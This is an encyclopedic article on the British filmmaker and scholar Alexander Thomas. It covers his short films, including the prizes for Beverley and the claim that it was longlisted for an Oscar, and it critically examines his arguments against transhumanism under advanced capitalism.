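# Alexander Thomas: filmmaker and scholar of transhumanism at the University of East London

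## Education and short films, 2006 to 2015

Alexander Thomas is a British-based film director and screenwriter who writes critically about transhumanism. Thomas's best-known film is *Beverley* (2015), a 25-minute drama about a mixed-race teenager who falls in with skinheads in Leicester in 1980. Thomas later earned a doctorate at the University of East London (UEL), where Thomas leads the undergraduate degree in media production, and published a book, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, in 2024. The documentary director Alex Thomas, a member of BAFTA's Breakthrough scheme, is a different person.

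Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to radically enhance human capacities and direct their own evolution. For example, a brain implant might give a healthy person a far better memory. Transhumanists' hopes rest largely on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), which they see as converging. Thomas's criticism focuses on how these technologies develop under "advanced capitalism", Thomas's term for the present economic order, in which competition and profit steer technology.

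The University of East London's staff profile, *Dr Alexander Thomas*, lists a first-class degree in English literature and philosophy from Cardiff, then part of the University of Wales. Two master's degrees followed, both with distinction, in creative writing at St Andrews and in directing for television and film at the University of Westminster. The profile gives no dates for these degrees, but Thomas probably studied at Westminster around 2009 to 2011. IMDb's *Alexander Thomas* lists Thomas as an assistant director on other people's shorts (*The Premonition*, *Banquet Royale*, *Mosa*) in 2009 and 2010, and one of Thomas's own films won student prizes in 2011.

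### The first four films

Thomas has directed five shorts. IMDb and UEL's research repository list the same titles, but only one of the dates matches. The repository lists the last film, *Beverley*, as Thomas (2020), five years after it was first shown.

| Film | Year on IMDb | Year in Thomas's repository entries | Thomas's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Portobello: Attack of the Clones* | 2006 | 2011 | director |
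| *Entropy* | 2010 | 2011 | writer and director |
| *ChatRoulette* | 2013 | 2013 | director |
| *The UnDream* | 2013 | 2014 | director |
| *Beverley* | 2015 | 2020 | writer and director |

The IMDb dates are better. *The UnDream* was already winning festival prizes in 2013, and *Beverley* premiered in January 2015. The repository's dates for those two films, 20 January 2014 and 2 May 2020, appear beside links to Vimeo and YouTube, so they are probably when the videos went online. The two sources' dates for *Portobello* are five years apart and nothing comparable explains the gap, so 2006 is more likely but not certain.

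*Portobello* is also the film about which least is known. IMDb credits Thomas as director but gives no plot. The title borrows from a *Star Wars* film, so on its own it isn't evidence of an early interest in cloning.

The Spanish festival ALCINE lists *Entropy* as a 14-minute film from 2010. Solomon Jones, an evolutionary biologist, is too absorbed in work to notice his family's troubles. The audience sees him through Isaac, a teenager who likes quantum physics but cares more about shielding a little brother, Charlie, from the household. An accident shifts Jones's attention, and a kind of harmony follows. IMDb's synopsis describes the film as a modern fable inspired by the Edge group, presumably the online forum where scientists write for the general public. According to IMDb, it won best student film at the StokeYourFires festival in 2011. It also won best script (awarded to Thomas) and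 best performances at that year's National Student Film Festival, where it was nominated for best film.

Thomas wrote but did not direct one more short, *Lady Windermere* (2011). Two films followed in 2013. One of them, *ChatRoulette*, shares its name with a website that pairs strangers at random for video chat, but IMDb and the repository list only the title, the year and Thomas's credit as director.

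*The UnDream*, which runs 18 minutes, is better documented. Its main character, Tom, is an insomniac who cannot switch off an inner monologue and walks through a deserted town at midnight. Tom begins to feel that someone is following, and the synopsis in IMDb's *The UnDream* leaves open whether anyone is. Thomas directed the film, and the repository entry, Thomas (2014), *The Undream*, credits the screenplay to J. Scharf and names A. Moreno and N. Alsharif as producers. Meteor Filmstudio's portfolio page, *The Undream*, classes the film as a comedy drama and lists two London prizes from 2013: the audience award for best short at the East End Film Festival and a Golden Trellick at the Portobello Film Festival.

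IMDb lists Kristóf Deák, a Hungarian director who had also studied directing at Westminster, as the editor of *The UnDream*. Deák later edited *Beverley* too.

### *Beverley*

The idea for *Beverley* came from *Casuals*, a documentary about the football terrace fashion of that name that its producer, Cass Pennant, released in 2012. Pennant has written nine books on football hooliganism, and his autobiography became the feature film *Cass*. *Rude Girl and Rude Boys* (Farfort, 2020) is an interview with him that is dated 2020 but evidently took place in 2015, while *Beverley* was still showing at festivals. In it, he said he had not believed that female casuals existed until he tracked down a few. One was Beverley Thompson, by then a mother living in Brixton.

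Pennant took Thompson back to Leicester, which she had not visited for decades, because he thinks people remember events more vividly where they happened. On the train she told him she had been a casual only briefly and had also been a rude girl, a female follower of two-tone. Two-tone was a British style of the late 1970s and early 1980s that mixed Jamaican ska with punk. It started in Coventry, and bands such as the Specials and the Selecter deliberately put black and white musicians on stage together as a statement. Thompson had felt she fitted in with neither black nor white people. Pennant told Farfort that Thompson began to feel accepted as British when Pauline Black, the Selecter's singer, emerged with a message of unity.

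About a year after *Casuals*, Pennant and Thomas recorded a longer interview with Thompson, and Thomas wrote the script. Pennant wanted to do for two-tone what *Quadrophenia* had done for the Mods. He also had a more personal reason, as his children are mixed-race and he saw far-right groups and riots returning to the cities where they had appeared in the 1980s. Nobody was going to give the pair a million pounds for a feature, so they raised money from the public for a short that could serve as a calling card. The British Council's catalogue entry for *Beverley* lists Thompson as associate producer. It is unclear how closely the plot follows her life.

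In the film, Bev (Laya Lewis) moves with her family from a poor inner-city district to a white suburb of Leicester. Her father, Travis (Winston Ellis), has come into a large sum of money. The move ought to be a step up, but the London Short Film Festival's programme note stresses that the suburb is safe only in theory (LSFF, *Beverley*). Jowett (2015) describes the rest of the family in a review for the website UK Film Review. The mother, Janine (Vicky McClure), knows what sort of welcome to expect. Bev's younger sister, Jess (Sennia Nanua), tries to grow flowers in the front garden and runs into trouble with the neighbours. Their brother, Carl (Corey Trevor), is autistic.

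Bev makes friends with a group of skinheads and is drawn to one of them, Wilson (Kieran Hardcastle). They half accept her, but they also make racial remarks and bully Carl, whom she keeps trying to protect. The clothing retailer 80s Casual Classics, which supported the production and contributed to the wardrobe, calls the gang confused white supremacists in its *Beverley Short Film Blog* and notes the irony that many racist skinheads loved black music. Jowett's milder account makes the group sound more like bad friends than ideologues. On either reading, Bev and the skinheads enjoy the same records, but this does not settle whether she belongs with them.

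Rael Jones composed the film's score, and the music credits on Shortfilmwire include Neville Staple of the Specials and Ranking Roger of the Beat, two of the era's best-known singers.

Pennant insisted on filming in the Midlands, partly for authenticity and partly because film crews have to pay for everything in London, whereas Leicester offered help. The *Leicester Mercury* publicised the search for actors and extras, and local drama groups supplied some of the cast. Hardcastle, Tom Cowling and the 12-year-old Nanua came from the Television Workshop in Nottingham, where McClure had also trained. McClure, who already had a BAFTA, was free only in the Easter holidays, so the shoot had to fit around her. Thomas and Pennant cast only the lead in London. They had cut about twenty candidates to four when they heard that Lewis, known from the television series *Skins*, was interested. Pennant told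 Farfort that Lewis had always been Thomas's first choice.

Nanua soon afterwards won the lead in the feature *The Girl with All the Gifts*.

After the premiere at the London Short Film Festival, Pennant and Thomas took the film to pubs, colleges and music festivals as well as the usual circuit. Pennant thought it was a little too commercial for festival taste and credited audiences for its success. He said the judges at Derby waited to hear what the audience thought before deciding. He also said that young viewers came up after screenings to say they met the same prejudice "in a different way", and that young actors took the script home and asked their parents whether such things had really happened. This is a producer's account of his own film, but it is fairly specific and fits the audience he had said he wanted.

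There is much less professional criticism. In a short, warm review from October 2015, Jowett praises Lewis's performance and the energy the music brings to a hard subject, and treats the open ending as an invitation to continue the story. Jowett says little about the direction. The review also attributes the film's authenticity to Pennant's having grown up in Leicester, which is probably a mistake, because in the interview Thompson is the one with a past in Leicester.

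### Prizes and the Oscar claim

The University of East London profile credits Thomas with four "multi-award winning" shorts, and *Beverley* with more than 100 screenings, 38 awards and an Oscar longlisting. Some of these claims are easier to support than others.

*Entropy*, *The UnDream* and *Beverley* all have named prizes. The fourth film would have to be *Portobello* or *ChatRoulette*, but the profile does not identify it. UEL counts 38 awards and 80s Casual Classics counts 36, including a National Film Award in 2017, while IMDb lists 13 wins and two nominations for Thomas altogether. None of the three itemises its total. UEL may have counted later than 80s Casual Classics. IMDb's figure may be lower because few small festivals report their results to the site, but nothing confirms that.

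The named prizes are respectable enough without a grand total. Meteor Filmstudio's *Beverley* gives a selection:

- Best of festival at the St Louis International Film Festival
- Best film at the Derby and Portobello film festivals
- Best short at Southampton
- Best UK short at the London Independent Film Festival
- Best screenplay at Manchester and at Portsmouth

Meteor Filmstudio produced Deák's own work, so this list also comes from a source connected to the film. The film news site VIMooZ independently confirmed the most important prize, reporting that *Beverley* won "Best of Fest" at St Louis in 2015 and that Chris King's *Birthday* won the separate prize for best live-action short.

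St Louis matters because a short film can become eligible for an Oscar by winning a listed prize at a listed festival. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *88th Academy Awards Short Films Qualifying Festival List* includes Best of Fest at St Louis. The 2015 festival took place in November, according to HEC Media's *Webster film student wins multiple awards at the St. Louis Filmmakers Showcase* (2015). That was too late for the 88th awards but within the period for the 89th, which ran from October 2015 to September 2016 under the Academy's rules. The next year's list may have differed, since the Academy reserves the right to change it, but Meteor Filmstudio also marks the St Louis prize as an Oscar qualification.

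Qualifying made the film eligible, but the filmmakers still had to submit it with proof of the prize by 3 October 2016. Volunteers from the Academy's short film and animation branch then watched every entry and scored it from 6 to 10. At most ten films with average scores above 7.5 made the shortlist, from which the branch chose five nominees. The rules have no stage called a "longlist".

According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *10 Live Action Shorts Advance in 2016 Oscar Race*, 137 live-action shorts qualified for the 89th awards and ten advanced. *Beverley* was not among the ten, so UEL's "longlisted" most likely means that the film was one of the 137. The St Louis prize makes this plausible, but UEL is the only source for the claim that Thomas and Pennant entered the film. One of the ten was *Sing*, which Deák directed. It won the Oscar, according to Study in Hungary's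 *Webinar by Oscar-winning director Kristóf Deák* (2021).

*Beverley* drew some interest from the film industry. Pennant told Farfort that he had recently begun talking to people in the industry about a feature, and 80s Casual Classics later gave its title as *Rude Girl*. Thomas's directing credits on IMDb are all for shorts, the latest of which is *Beverley*.

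## Teaching and doctoral research at the University of East London, 2017 to 2022

*Beverley* was still winning prizes in 2017, the year of Thomas's earliest known essay on transhumanism. Thomas also taught at UEL. The author's note to *Andrew Feenberg, 'Technosystem'*, a book review by Thomas from 2018, describes Thomas as a doctoral student and visiting lecturer in film, English and academic skills who had previously been a senior lecturer in UEL's Language Centre. By the time of Thomas's 2020 review, *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, Thomas was a lecturer and led the BA in Media Production. The author profile at The Conversation, which postdates the doctorate, lists Thomas as "Senior Lecturer in Media Production and Film", and Bristol University Press's page for the 2024 book also gives Thomas's rank as senior lecturer. Thomas was still leading the degree in May 2025,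 according to AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2025). None of these sources gives an exact date for any appointment.

Thomas teaches in the School of Arts and Creative Industries, but the doctorate came from the School of Social Sciences. According to UEL's repository, Thomas completed the thesis on 16 December 2022 and it went online on 8 March 2023. The repository doesn't give an enrolment date, but a later article, *On Progress and Reason*, cites a lecture by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu that Thomas accessed on 21 March 2017, so reading for the doctorate had probably begun by then.

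Thomas's supervisors were Erika Cudworth, Steve Hobden and Debra Shaw, whom he thanks in the acknowledgements of *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024). All three have written on posthumanism, Cudworth and Hobden in *Posthuman International Relations* (2011) and Shaw in *Posthuman Urbanism* (2018). Much of Thomas's case against transhumanism comes from critical posthumanism, a school of thought that rejects the idea of humans as separate from, and superior to, other life and technology. The supervisors' influence is clear in both of his book reviews, which recommend Cudworth and Hobden's book as a remedy for what the reviewed author lacks.

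It is less clear how Thomas, a filmmaker, came to this subject. The episode description for The Good Robot's *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*, a 2025 interview, introduces Thomas as a filmmaker and academic and goes straight to the book. Neither the thesis abstract nor the book's acknowledgements explain the move. Thomas's first degree was partly in philosophy, and *Entropy* has a scientist at its centre, but none of these sources connects either fact with the research. The film work and the research did overlap socially, since Thomas thanks Cass Pennant and Kristóf Deák, among other friends, in the acknowledgements for listening to the ideas.

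### The 2017 essay

Thomas first outlined the project in July 2017 in *Super-intelligence and eternal life*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Thomas (2017) starts from a statement by two leading transhumanists, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, that transhumanism needs "inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning of our knowledge". Thomas argues that advanced capitalism defeats all three.

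The essay argues that competition harms plurality by pushing everyone towards whatever the market rewards. Its other two arguments, about control of information and people the economy no longer needs, anticipate what the 2024 book calls data totalitarianism and systemic dehumanization. The essay also includes some remarks on superintelligent AI.

Savulescu is one of Thomas's main opponents in the essay. He holds that powerful technology, liberal democracy and human moral nature together threaten humanity with extinction. Since he thinks nobody can stop the technology, he wants to improve human morality by biological means. Thomas replies that moral failings have social causes, and that the institutions that would prescribe the treatment may be partly to blame for them. His reply raises a good question for Savulescu, but it doesn't show that a treatment would fail, because a failing can have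 both social and biological causes.

### Transcendent conformity

Thomas illustrates how competition erodes plurality with the example of students who take pills to get better results. The essay gives this only a few lines, but the example can be extended. Suppose a university awards a limited number of top grades. A few students start taking a pill that helps them study for longer, and their marks rise. Students who abstain fall in the ranking, although their work is as good as before. Some of them then take the pill too, which raises the standard again and puts those who still refuse at a greater disadvantage. Once everybody takes it, the ranking may look much as it did at the start, but any student who stops risks falling behind.

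Thomas then replaces the pill with genetic engineering or nanotechnology. Someone who refused those might become "socially and economically moribund", and so "we literally have to transcend in order to conform (and survive)". *Transcendent Conformity*, a chapter in the 2021 collection *Postdigital Humans*, repeats that sentence almost word for word and gives the idea its name. Competition makes enhancement a condition of keeping up, even though it sounds like liberation. Thomas sees the same pressure on armies, citing an attempt by DARPA, a US military research agency, to create "metabolically dominant soldiers". Since almost any human trait could serve the market more efficiently, the process has no natural end. It might eventually produce a very efficient non-human entity with no purpose that a present-day person would value.

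Thomas gives little evidence in the essay. He mentions reports that more students are taking pills, but he gives no figures and doesn't say how much the pills raise grades. His argument can still hold, because students feel the same pressure if they merely believe their rivals have an advantage.

How much choice competition removes depends partly on what the enhancement is for. A pill that only raises a student's rank works at other students' expense, whereas a treatment that prevents dementia helps the patient whatever other people do, and anyone who refuses it loses only that protection. Many enhancements would do both. A better memory, for example, might make someone a better doctor as well as a stronger candidate for the job. Thomas does not separate these benefits in the essay, and his argument is much stronger for benefits that come at other people's expense.

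It also matters whether everyone competes on the same scale. Exams rank students by marks, but workers and companies can sometimes win by being different. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist whom Thomas quotes in the 2021 chapter, expects enhancement technologies to increase diversity because people will use them to express their individuality. His prediction could hold for fashion or art but not for exams.

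Equal access would not restore the choice, and might make things worse. Free pills for every student would end the unfairness to those who can't afford them, but would also put those students under pressure to take them, since in Thomas's account "everyone with access" must take part to keep up. Policies that share enhancement widely, which techno-progressives such as James Hughes want, therefore address inclusivity but not plurality.

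Rules look more promising. If a pill only reshuffles the ranking, students as a group bear its costs and side effects without any benefit, so most of them have a reason to support a ban that binds everyone. A university could enforce one, at least in principle, or it could make less depend on rank. Students would lose more from a ban if the pill also helped them learn.

States are harder to restrain because no authority is above them, but competition doesn't make restraint impossible even for them. In *Transcendent Conformity*, Thomas quotes an open letter on autonomous weapons whose signatories thought a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. They wrote the letter because they believed governments could still prevent the race.

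Pressure to acquire an ability can't be the whole objection, because almost everyone now has to learn to read to hold a job, and few people regard that as a loss of freedom. Thomas also has to show that competition pushes people towards the wrong things, and he relies on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg for this.

### Feenberg's technosystem and the question of agency

In *Technosystem* (2017), Feenberg treats markets, administrations and technologies as parts of one interconnected system, which modern societies call rational because it is efficient. Yet technical reasoning can only show people how to reach a goal, and they need experience and values to choose one. If Feenberg is right, a competitive economy will keep making people better at tasks whether or not the tasks are worth doing. The student example lacks this premise.

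In the 2018 review, Thomas accepts Feenberg's account of the problem but doubts his solution. Feenberg hopes that protesters and ordinary users can bring their interests into the design of technology. He borrows the idea of "concretization" from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who considered a design elegant when a single structure served many functions, and extends it to designs that serve many social groups. Thomas objects that describing such a design does not give anyone the power to demand it. Feenberg often cites environmental campaigns as successes, but environmental damage continues at a dangerous pace. Feenberg also concedes that the public usually intervenes after a technology is released, which Thomas fears may be too late for nanotechnology or AI.

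De Gruyter Brill's page for Feenberg's book quotes the review's praise ("engaging, lucid and illuminating") but not its reservations. Thomas is open to a similar complaint, because he ends his 2017 essay by calling for a politics with "explicit humane values" without proposing any particular policy.

The 2021 chapter adds an account of agency, the capacity to act and make a difference. In it, Thomas criticizes "morphological freedom", which Sandberg defines as a right to modify oneself according to one's desires. He argues that this presupposes a person who decides alone and free from influence. He draws on Katherine Hayles, a theorist who stresses how much human thinking happens outside consciousness and how much depends on machines. People rely on power grids, banks and water supplies, which rely on computers that interpret information and make decisions. Hayles calls these combinations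 of human and technical thinking "cognitive assemblages".

High-frequency trading is the chapter's clearest example. Algorithms buy and sell faster than any person can supervise, and competition between them has led to sudden market failures. People built the system, but they do not make decisions about individual trades as they happen.

Thomas sees a more intimate threat in the collection of personal data. Drawing on Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", he describes companies that use behavioural data to predict what people will do and then to steer it. Zuboff's examples range from timing the appearance of a "buy" button to shutting down a car's engine when the driver is late with an insurance payment. If companies can shape what people want, a right to modify oneself according to one's desires protects less than it seems to. Thomas admits that the effectiveness of political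 manipulation, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, is disputed, so the chapter's darkest passages depend on the techniques improving.

If the freely choosing individual is a myth, as critical posthumanists say, competition can't take that individual's freedom away. This difficulty runs through the chapter. Thomas responds with Cudworth and Hobden's idea that agency depends on a person's situation as well as on inborn capacity. A student then has some agency, but less if refusing a pill could mean losing their degree. Thomas also rejects the more radical view that people and objects are all actors in a flat network, because it cannot explain why some have power over others.

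This makes the argument more plausible but milder. If agency comes in degrees, a legal right to refuse enhancement still gives people some protection. Sandberg's principle would be incomplete, which is a smaller fault than the naivety Thomas finds in it.

### Criticizing the critics

Thomas was also dissatisfied with posthumanism. Francesca Ferrando's *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019) rejects any single model of the human, humanity's privileged place among species, and rigid oppositions such as mind and body. In his 2020 review of the book, Thomas admires Ferrando's clarity and her history of the movement, but finds her too conciliatory. Ferrando calls posthumanism a "philosophy of mediation" and does not entirely dismiss any school of thought, including transhumanism. Thomas thinks this tone is untenable in a book that also discusses slavery and genocide.

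Thomas's more serious objection is to Ferrando's blurring of boundaries. Ferrando questions the line between living and non-living things, and even the special importance of sentience, the capacity to feel. Thomas replies that ethical judgements need some of these distinctions. Ferrando also suggests that advanced AI will not learn to discriminate against humans if they give up thinking in opposites, which Thomas says "borders on the simplistic". Thomas prefers complexity theory, as used by Cudworth and Hobden, which treats everything as connected but still allows people to draw provisional boundaries between systems.

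*On Progress and Reason*, which appeared in the *International Journal of Sociology and Social Policy* in 2020, develops these objections into a position of its own. Thomas spends much of the article tracing transhumanist hopes back to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who imagined unlimited improvement of the human race, and to Winwood Reade, whose *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872) predicted that science would bring immortality. The historian of ideas Christopher Coenen connects Reade's vision with British imperialism. Thomas sees the same attitude in the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expects humans to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Moravec's words support Thomas's case better than Reade's do, because a doctrine can be right even if its early advocates held unpleasant views.

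The new claim is that transhumanists can use posthumanist ideas for their own ends. Posthumanists question the boundary between humans and other animals to protect animals. A transhumanist can question the boundary between humans and machines in the same way, then set aside human rights that obstruct technical progress. Thomas also sees a resemblance between the posthumanist Rosi Braidotti's wish for the self to merge with the cosmos and the transhumanist dream of a digital hive mind. Robert Ranisch and Stefan Sorgner go further and suggest that the two movements may differ mainly in style. Thomas calls that a misrepresentation, but the article's own examples make the suggestion more plausible than Thomas allows.

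Thomas proposes to strengthen posthumanism with two ideas. The first is Feenberg's claim that reason has an ethical side as well as an instrumental one, so values are more than private preferences. The second is a minimal ethics from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought that nobody could state the absolute good, but that "what the inhuman is we know very well indeed". On this view, progress means first of all preventing catastrophe, above all another Auschwitz.

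Adorno's principle lets a posthumanist condemn an atrocity without claiming to know the ideal form of human life. It helps less with everyday cases. People who agree that genocide is inhuman can still disagree about a student's pill, and the principle doesn't tell them how to settle it.

### The thesis as an immanent critique

The doctoral thesis, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2022), is an immanent critique, which means that it judges transhumanism by the values transhumanists claim for themselves. (The abstract has "imminent", evidently a slip.) Thomas starts from More and Vita-More's three principles, which many transhumanists would find hard to disown, whereas they could simply reject an outside critic's claim that humans have no right to redesign their own nature. Thomas then asks what would happen to those principles if enhancement developed under advanced capitalism,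 and concludes that transhumanism would fail by its own standards.

Transcendent conformity is a prediction, and someone who accepts the principles can still dispute it. It holds better for ranked contests than for medical benefits.

Transhumanists could also avoid the objection by caring less about the principles. More and Vita-More present them as only "one aspect" of transhumanism, and a person who mainly wants to live longer might accept some loss of plurality. An appeal to inclusivity is even less likely to persuade Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), which Thomas attacks in the essay, the article and the chapter, they propose legal incentives for people to take risks with their own bodies and accept "many harms along the way". Thomas needs Adorno here because he has to object to their values themselves.

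A third option for a techno-progressive is to accept the whole prediction and conclude that the economy should change. Thomas comes close to agreeing. According to the abstract, "radical social reform may be required" to realise the three principles, and ethics must develop alongside each new technology. If reform could realise them, the thesis has shown only that transhumanism is bad in combination with advanced capitalism, not that it is bad in itself.

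In the abstract, Thomas also makes the stronger claim that transhumanists treat technology as a tool they can use for any end, and that their devotion to technical progress leaves their philosophy unfit to stand for any other value. This criticism would apply under any economic system, but it is harder to prove because Hughes and other techno-progressives call themselves heirs of the Enlightenment and argue for social responsibility as well as better technology. Thomas would have to show that they abandon social responsibility whenever it conflicts with enhancement, and competition under capitalism is not enough to prove that.

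## The 2024 book and its reviewers

Bristol University Press published Thomas's *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* on 24 July 2024, in print and as a free download. The book grew out of the thesis and is also an immanent critique. Thomas argues that none of the three values More and Vita-More profess would survive under advanced capitalism. In his account, data totalitarianism (chapters 3 and 4) undermines the continuous questioning of knowledge, transcendent conformity (chapter 5) undermines plurality, and systemic dehumanization (chapter 6) undermines inclusivity. He sketches an alternative ethics in chapter 7.

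Parts of the book must be newer than the thesis, such as the passages on GPT-4 and the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno Optimist Manifesto*, which were both released in 2023. In the acknowledgements, Thomas thanks several of the people he criticizes, including Vita-More, Sandberg and Hughes, for talking to him about transhumanism.

Thomas calls anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement a "transhumanist", including people who reject the label, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This is reasonable, since the ideas have spread well beyond the organisations that use the name. But with so broad a definition, it is easy to hold one writer's remarks against others who would disown them. This problem matters most in chapter 6.

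### Data totalitarianism

Under data totalitarianism, people submit to the demands of the market rather than to a dictatorial state. Companies collect data about every part of life, use it to predict and steer behaviour, and ignore whatever they cannot measure or sell.

Thomas begins with More's attitude to progress. More holds every belief open to criticism, even the belief in reason, which sounds like the continuous questioning Thomas recommends. But More also wants perpetual progress, and his Extropian movement's motto was "forward, onward, upward". Thomas argues that More questions how to advance but never whether to. He compares this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of modern technology, in which people come to see the earth as a stock of resources and the soil as a mineral deposit. Heidegger thought people could come to be seen as resources too.

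In chapter 4 Thomas uses Zuboff's history of surveillance capitalism to explain how that happens. Companies discovered that they could use the traces people leave on websites to predict what those people would do next, and they sold the predictions to advertisers. More data made the predictions better, so companies had a reason to collect as much as possible, and smartphones gave them far more of it. Predictions can still be wrong, and the surest way to make them come true is to push people towards the predicted behaviour.

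The people who supply the data learn very little about what companies do with it. Trade secrecy hides the algorithms, and many are too complex for outsiders to follow anyway. Thomas concludes that knowledge becomes narrower because companies keep only what is useful to them, and more unequal because only they can use it. He also expects companies that need to grow to keep looking for new parts of life to turn into data.

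For his starkest example, a military one, Thomas quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Metadata are records such as when and where someone used a phone, as opposed to what they said. Thomas joins the remark to a passage about targeting phones from a report that the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald published the same year. An algorithm classifies a phone's pattern of use as probably an enemy's, and the military attacks the phone in the hope that the right person is holding it. The target is killed on the basis of a guess, with no chance to dispute it.

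The example shows how dangerous secret and unequal knowledge can be. It is a weaker example of data totalitarianism, because a state fired the weapon and the market did not require it to. Thomas notes that governments and companies have both relied on surveillance, but the case for a specifically commercial tyranny has to rest on Zuboff's history.

Thomas doesn't expect anyone to achieve total control. He argues that attempts to predict and manage people make society less predictable, for instance when hostile states use social media and deepfakes to spread confusion. He therefore uses "totalitarianism" to name an ambition for total control. But if that ambition always fails, people keep some ability to question what they hear, and Thomas doesn't say how much. Several of his sources, such as Zuboff and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, investigated these systems and published what they found.

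In a Polish-language review titled *Alexander Thomas, The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Damian Szczęch (2025) agrees that technology companies have enormous power but denies that it is total. Szczęch points to open-source software, including AI developed outside the big corporations, and to the European Union's rules on social media and AI.

Szczęch also explains that the book uses "knowledge" in two senses, for the beliefs that transhumanists say they want to question and for information that companies can turn into profit. Szczęch offers this as a clarification, but the distinction shows the weakest step in the argument, because a company can hoard commercial data without stopping anyone from doubting a philosophical belief. Thomas could reply that a company that shapes what people see and want also shapes what they think to question. That is plausible, but it depends on how well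 such manipulation works, and Thomas acknowledged in 2021 that this was disputed.

### Systemic dehumanization

Employers mostly value people for their work. If machines take over much of that work, many people could lose both their income and their bargaining power, while the machines' owners grow richer and can afford to enhance themselves. Thomas calls the result systemic dehumanization, in which the economy treats some people as surplus even if nobody wishes them harm. He thinks transhumanist ideas make this easier to accept, because they present people as information processors or as an early version due for replacement.

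The best example of this is Fuller and Lipinska's *The Proactionary Imperative*, in which a state that acts like a venture capitalist gives people incentives to take bodily risks, and everyone starts life "invested with Capital on which a return is expected". Suppose a company pays volunteers to test a brain implant. Someone who depends on a small state benefit has the same legal right to refuse as someone with savings, and so formally keeps their morphological freedom, but may feel unable to turn the offer down. The smaller the benefit, the less the company has to pay.

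Fuller goes further in *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019). He imagines a "Republic of Humanity" in which members earn their rights by showing that they can assert themselves against opposition. Machines could qualify, and some humans could fail to. Thomas accuses Fuller of genocidal ambitions and concludes that, for Fuller, only transhumanists have any right to life. Some of the passages Thomas quotes are alarming, including a prediction that people may come to defend ordinary murders routinely. But Thomas overstates at least one passage. Fuller says that ordinary people look like zombies to transhumanists, and that zombies can be dealt with either by killing them or by acting to "enable them to be fully alive". Thomas quotes both options, then summarizes Fuller's view as if Fuller had offered only killing.

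Elise Bohan, a transhumanist who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expects AI to take most jobs. According to Thomas, she rejects a universal basic income on the grounds that almost half of all people have an IQ below 100 and cannot be trusted to run their own lives. The designers of IQ tests set the average at 100, so the figure is no evidence for that claim. She thinks such people need "better drugs and better virtual worlds".

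Thomas's other main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute and whose work helped to inspire longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Bostrom has argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This holds only if the future can be expected to contain at least 10⁴⁰ lives (10²⁰ lives divided by a probability of 10⁻²⁰). Bostrom's count of future lives includes digital minds spread across space.

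Thomas objects that the number depends on guesses, such as that a machine can be conscious, and that it makes any real catastrophe look trivial. Olle Häggström, whom Thomas describes as part of the longtermist community, worries that someone could use such a sum to justify "a bit of genocide or so".

Nick Beckstead, another early longtermist, argued in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", because richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers. Thomas endorses Émile Torres's charge that such thinking supports white supremacy. Beckstead's premises are about output, not race, but his argument is good evidence for Thomas's case because it values lives partly by what people contribute to the economy.

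Savulescu fits the chapter less well. He and his co-author Ingmar Persson want moral enhancement to be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", which would restrict everyone's freedom but wouldn't treat anyone as surplus.

This shows what some transhumanists would accept. Thomas concedes that most would not fully back Fuller, though he argues that Fuller's proposals build on the way markets already work. But capitalist countries also pay pensions and disability benefits to people who do no paid work, largely because voters want them to, so exclusion depends on politics as well as economics.

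The step from exclusion to killing is the weakest in the book's argument. Thomas titles the chapter's conclusion "Genocide, the incipient event", and he names surveillance, advanced weapons and the rise of the far right as reasons for concern. These make mass violence easier to carry out or excuse, but they don't show that an economy with surplus people tends towards it. Thomas says only that it "could" result.

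### Hughes and publicly shared enhancement

Hughes agrees with Thomas that a free market would distribute enhancement unfairly. He proposes a democratic transhumanism in which politics makes the benefits widely available. This is the strongest reply to chapter 6, because it accepts much of what Thomas says about capitalism while still supporting enhancement.

Thomas's first answer is about power. In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded an institute to promote the ethical use of enhancement, and Hughes has cited polls suggesting that most members of the World Transhumanist Association shared his left-wing outlook. But by 2009, according to Hughes, libertarians supported by organisations backed by the investor Peter Thiel had replaced progressives as leaders of the association, by then renamed Humanity+. Hughes complained of "the hegemonic control of transhumanist discourse by wealthy Californian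 libertarians". Progressives' loss of control over one organisation doesn't show that a government could not run a fair programme, although the same investors would presumably lobby against it.

Thomas also argues that technoprogressives trust technology too much and so overlook how it can deepen political failures. He finds the same mistake in early advocates of enhancement such as the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both socialists. Thomas says they assumed that scientific progress would bring moral progress, even after the First World War had shown otherwise. Since neither man was defending capitalism, their example is some of Thomas's best evidence that transhumanism has faults of its own. It is weaker evidence against Hughes, whom Thomas calls a notable exception among transhumanists because Hughes has written openly about the contradictions in their ideas, including their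 belief in inevitable progress.

Dale Carrico, who coined the word "technoprogressive", eventually decided that progressives should not ally themselves with transhumanists. Carrico believes the future must stay open and plural, so no movement should pursue a particular version of it. Hughes could accept this and still want voters to have the option of public enhancement.

Thomas and Hughes are closer than the book suggests. In a passage on Sandberg, Thomas writes that people's ability to survive would be at risk unless enhancement technologies were "a freely and equally available public good". Hughes could agree with that, but they differ over whether a society can provide that good before it has changed its economy. They also differ over the pressure to conform, which free access would not remove.

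### The ethics of chapter 7

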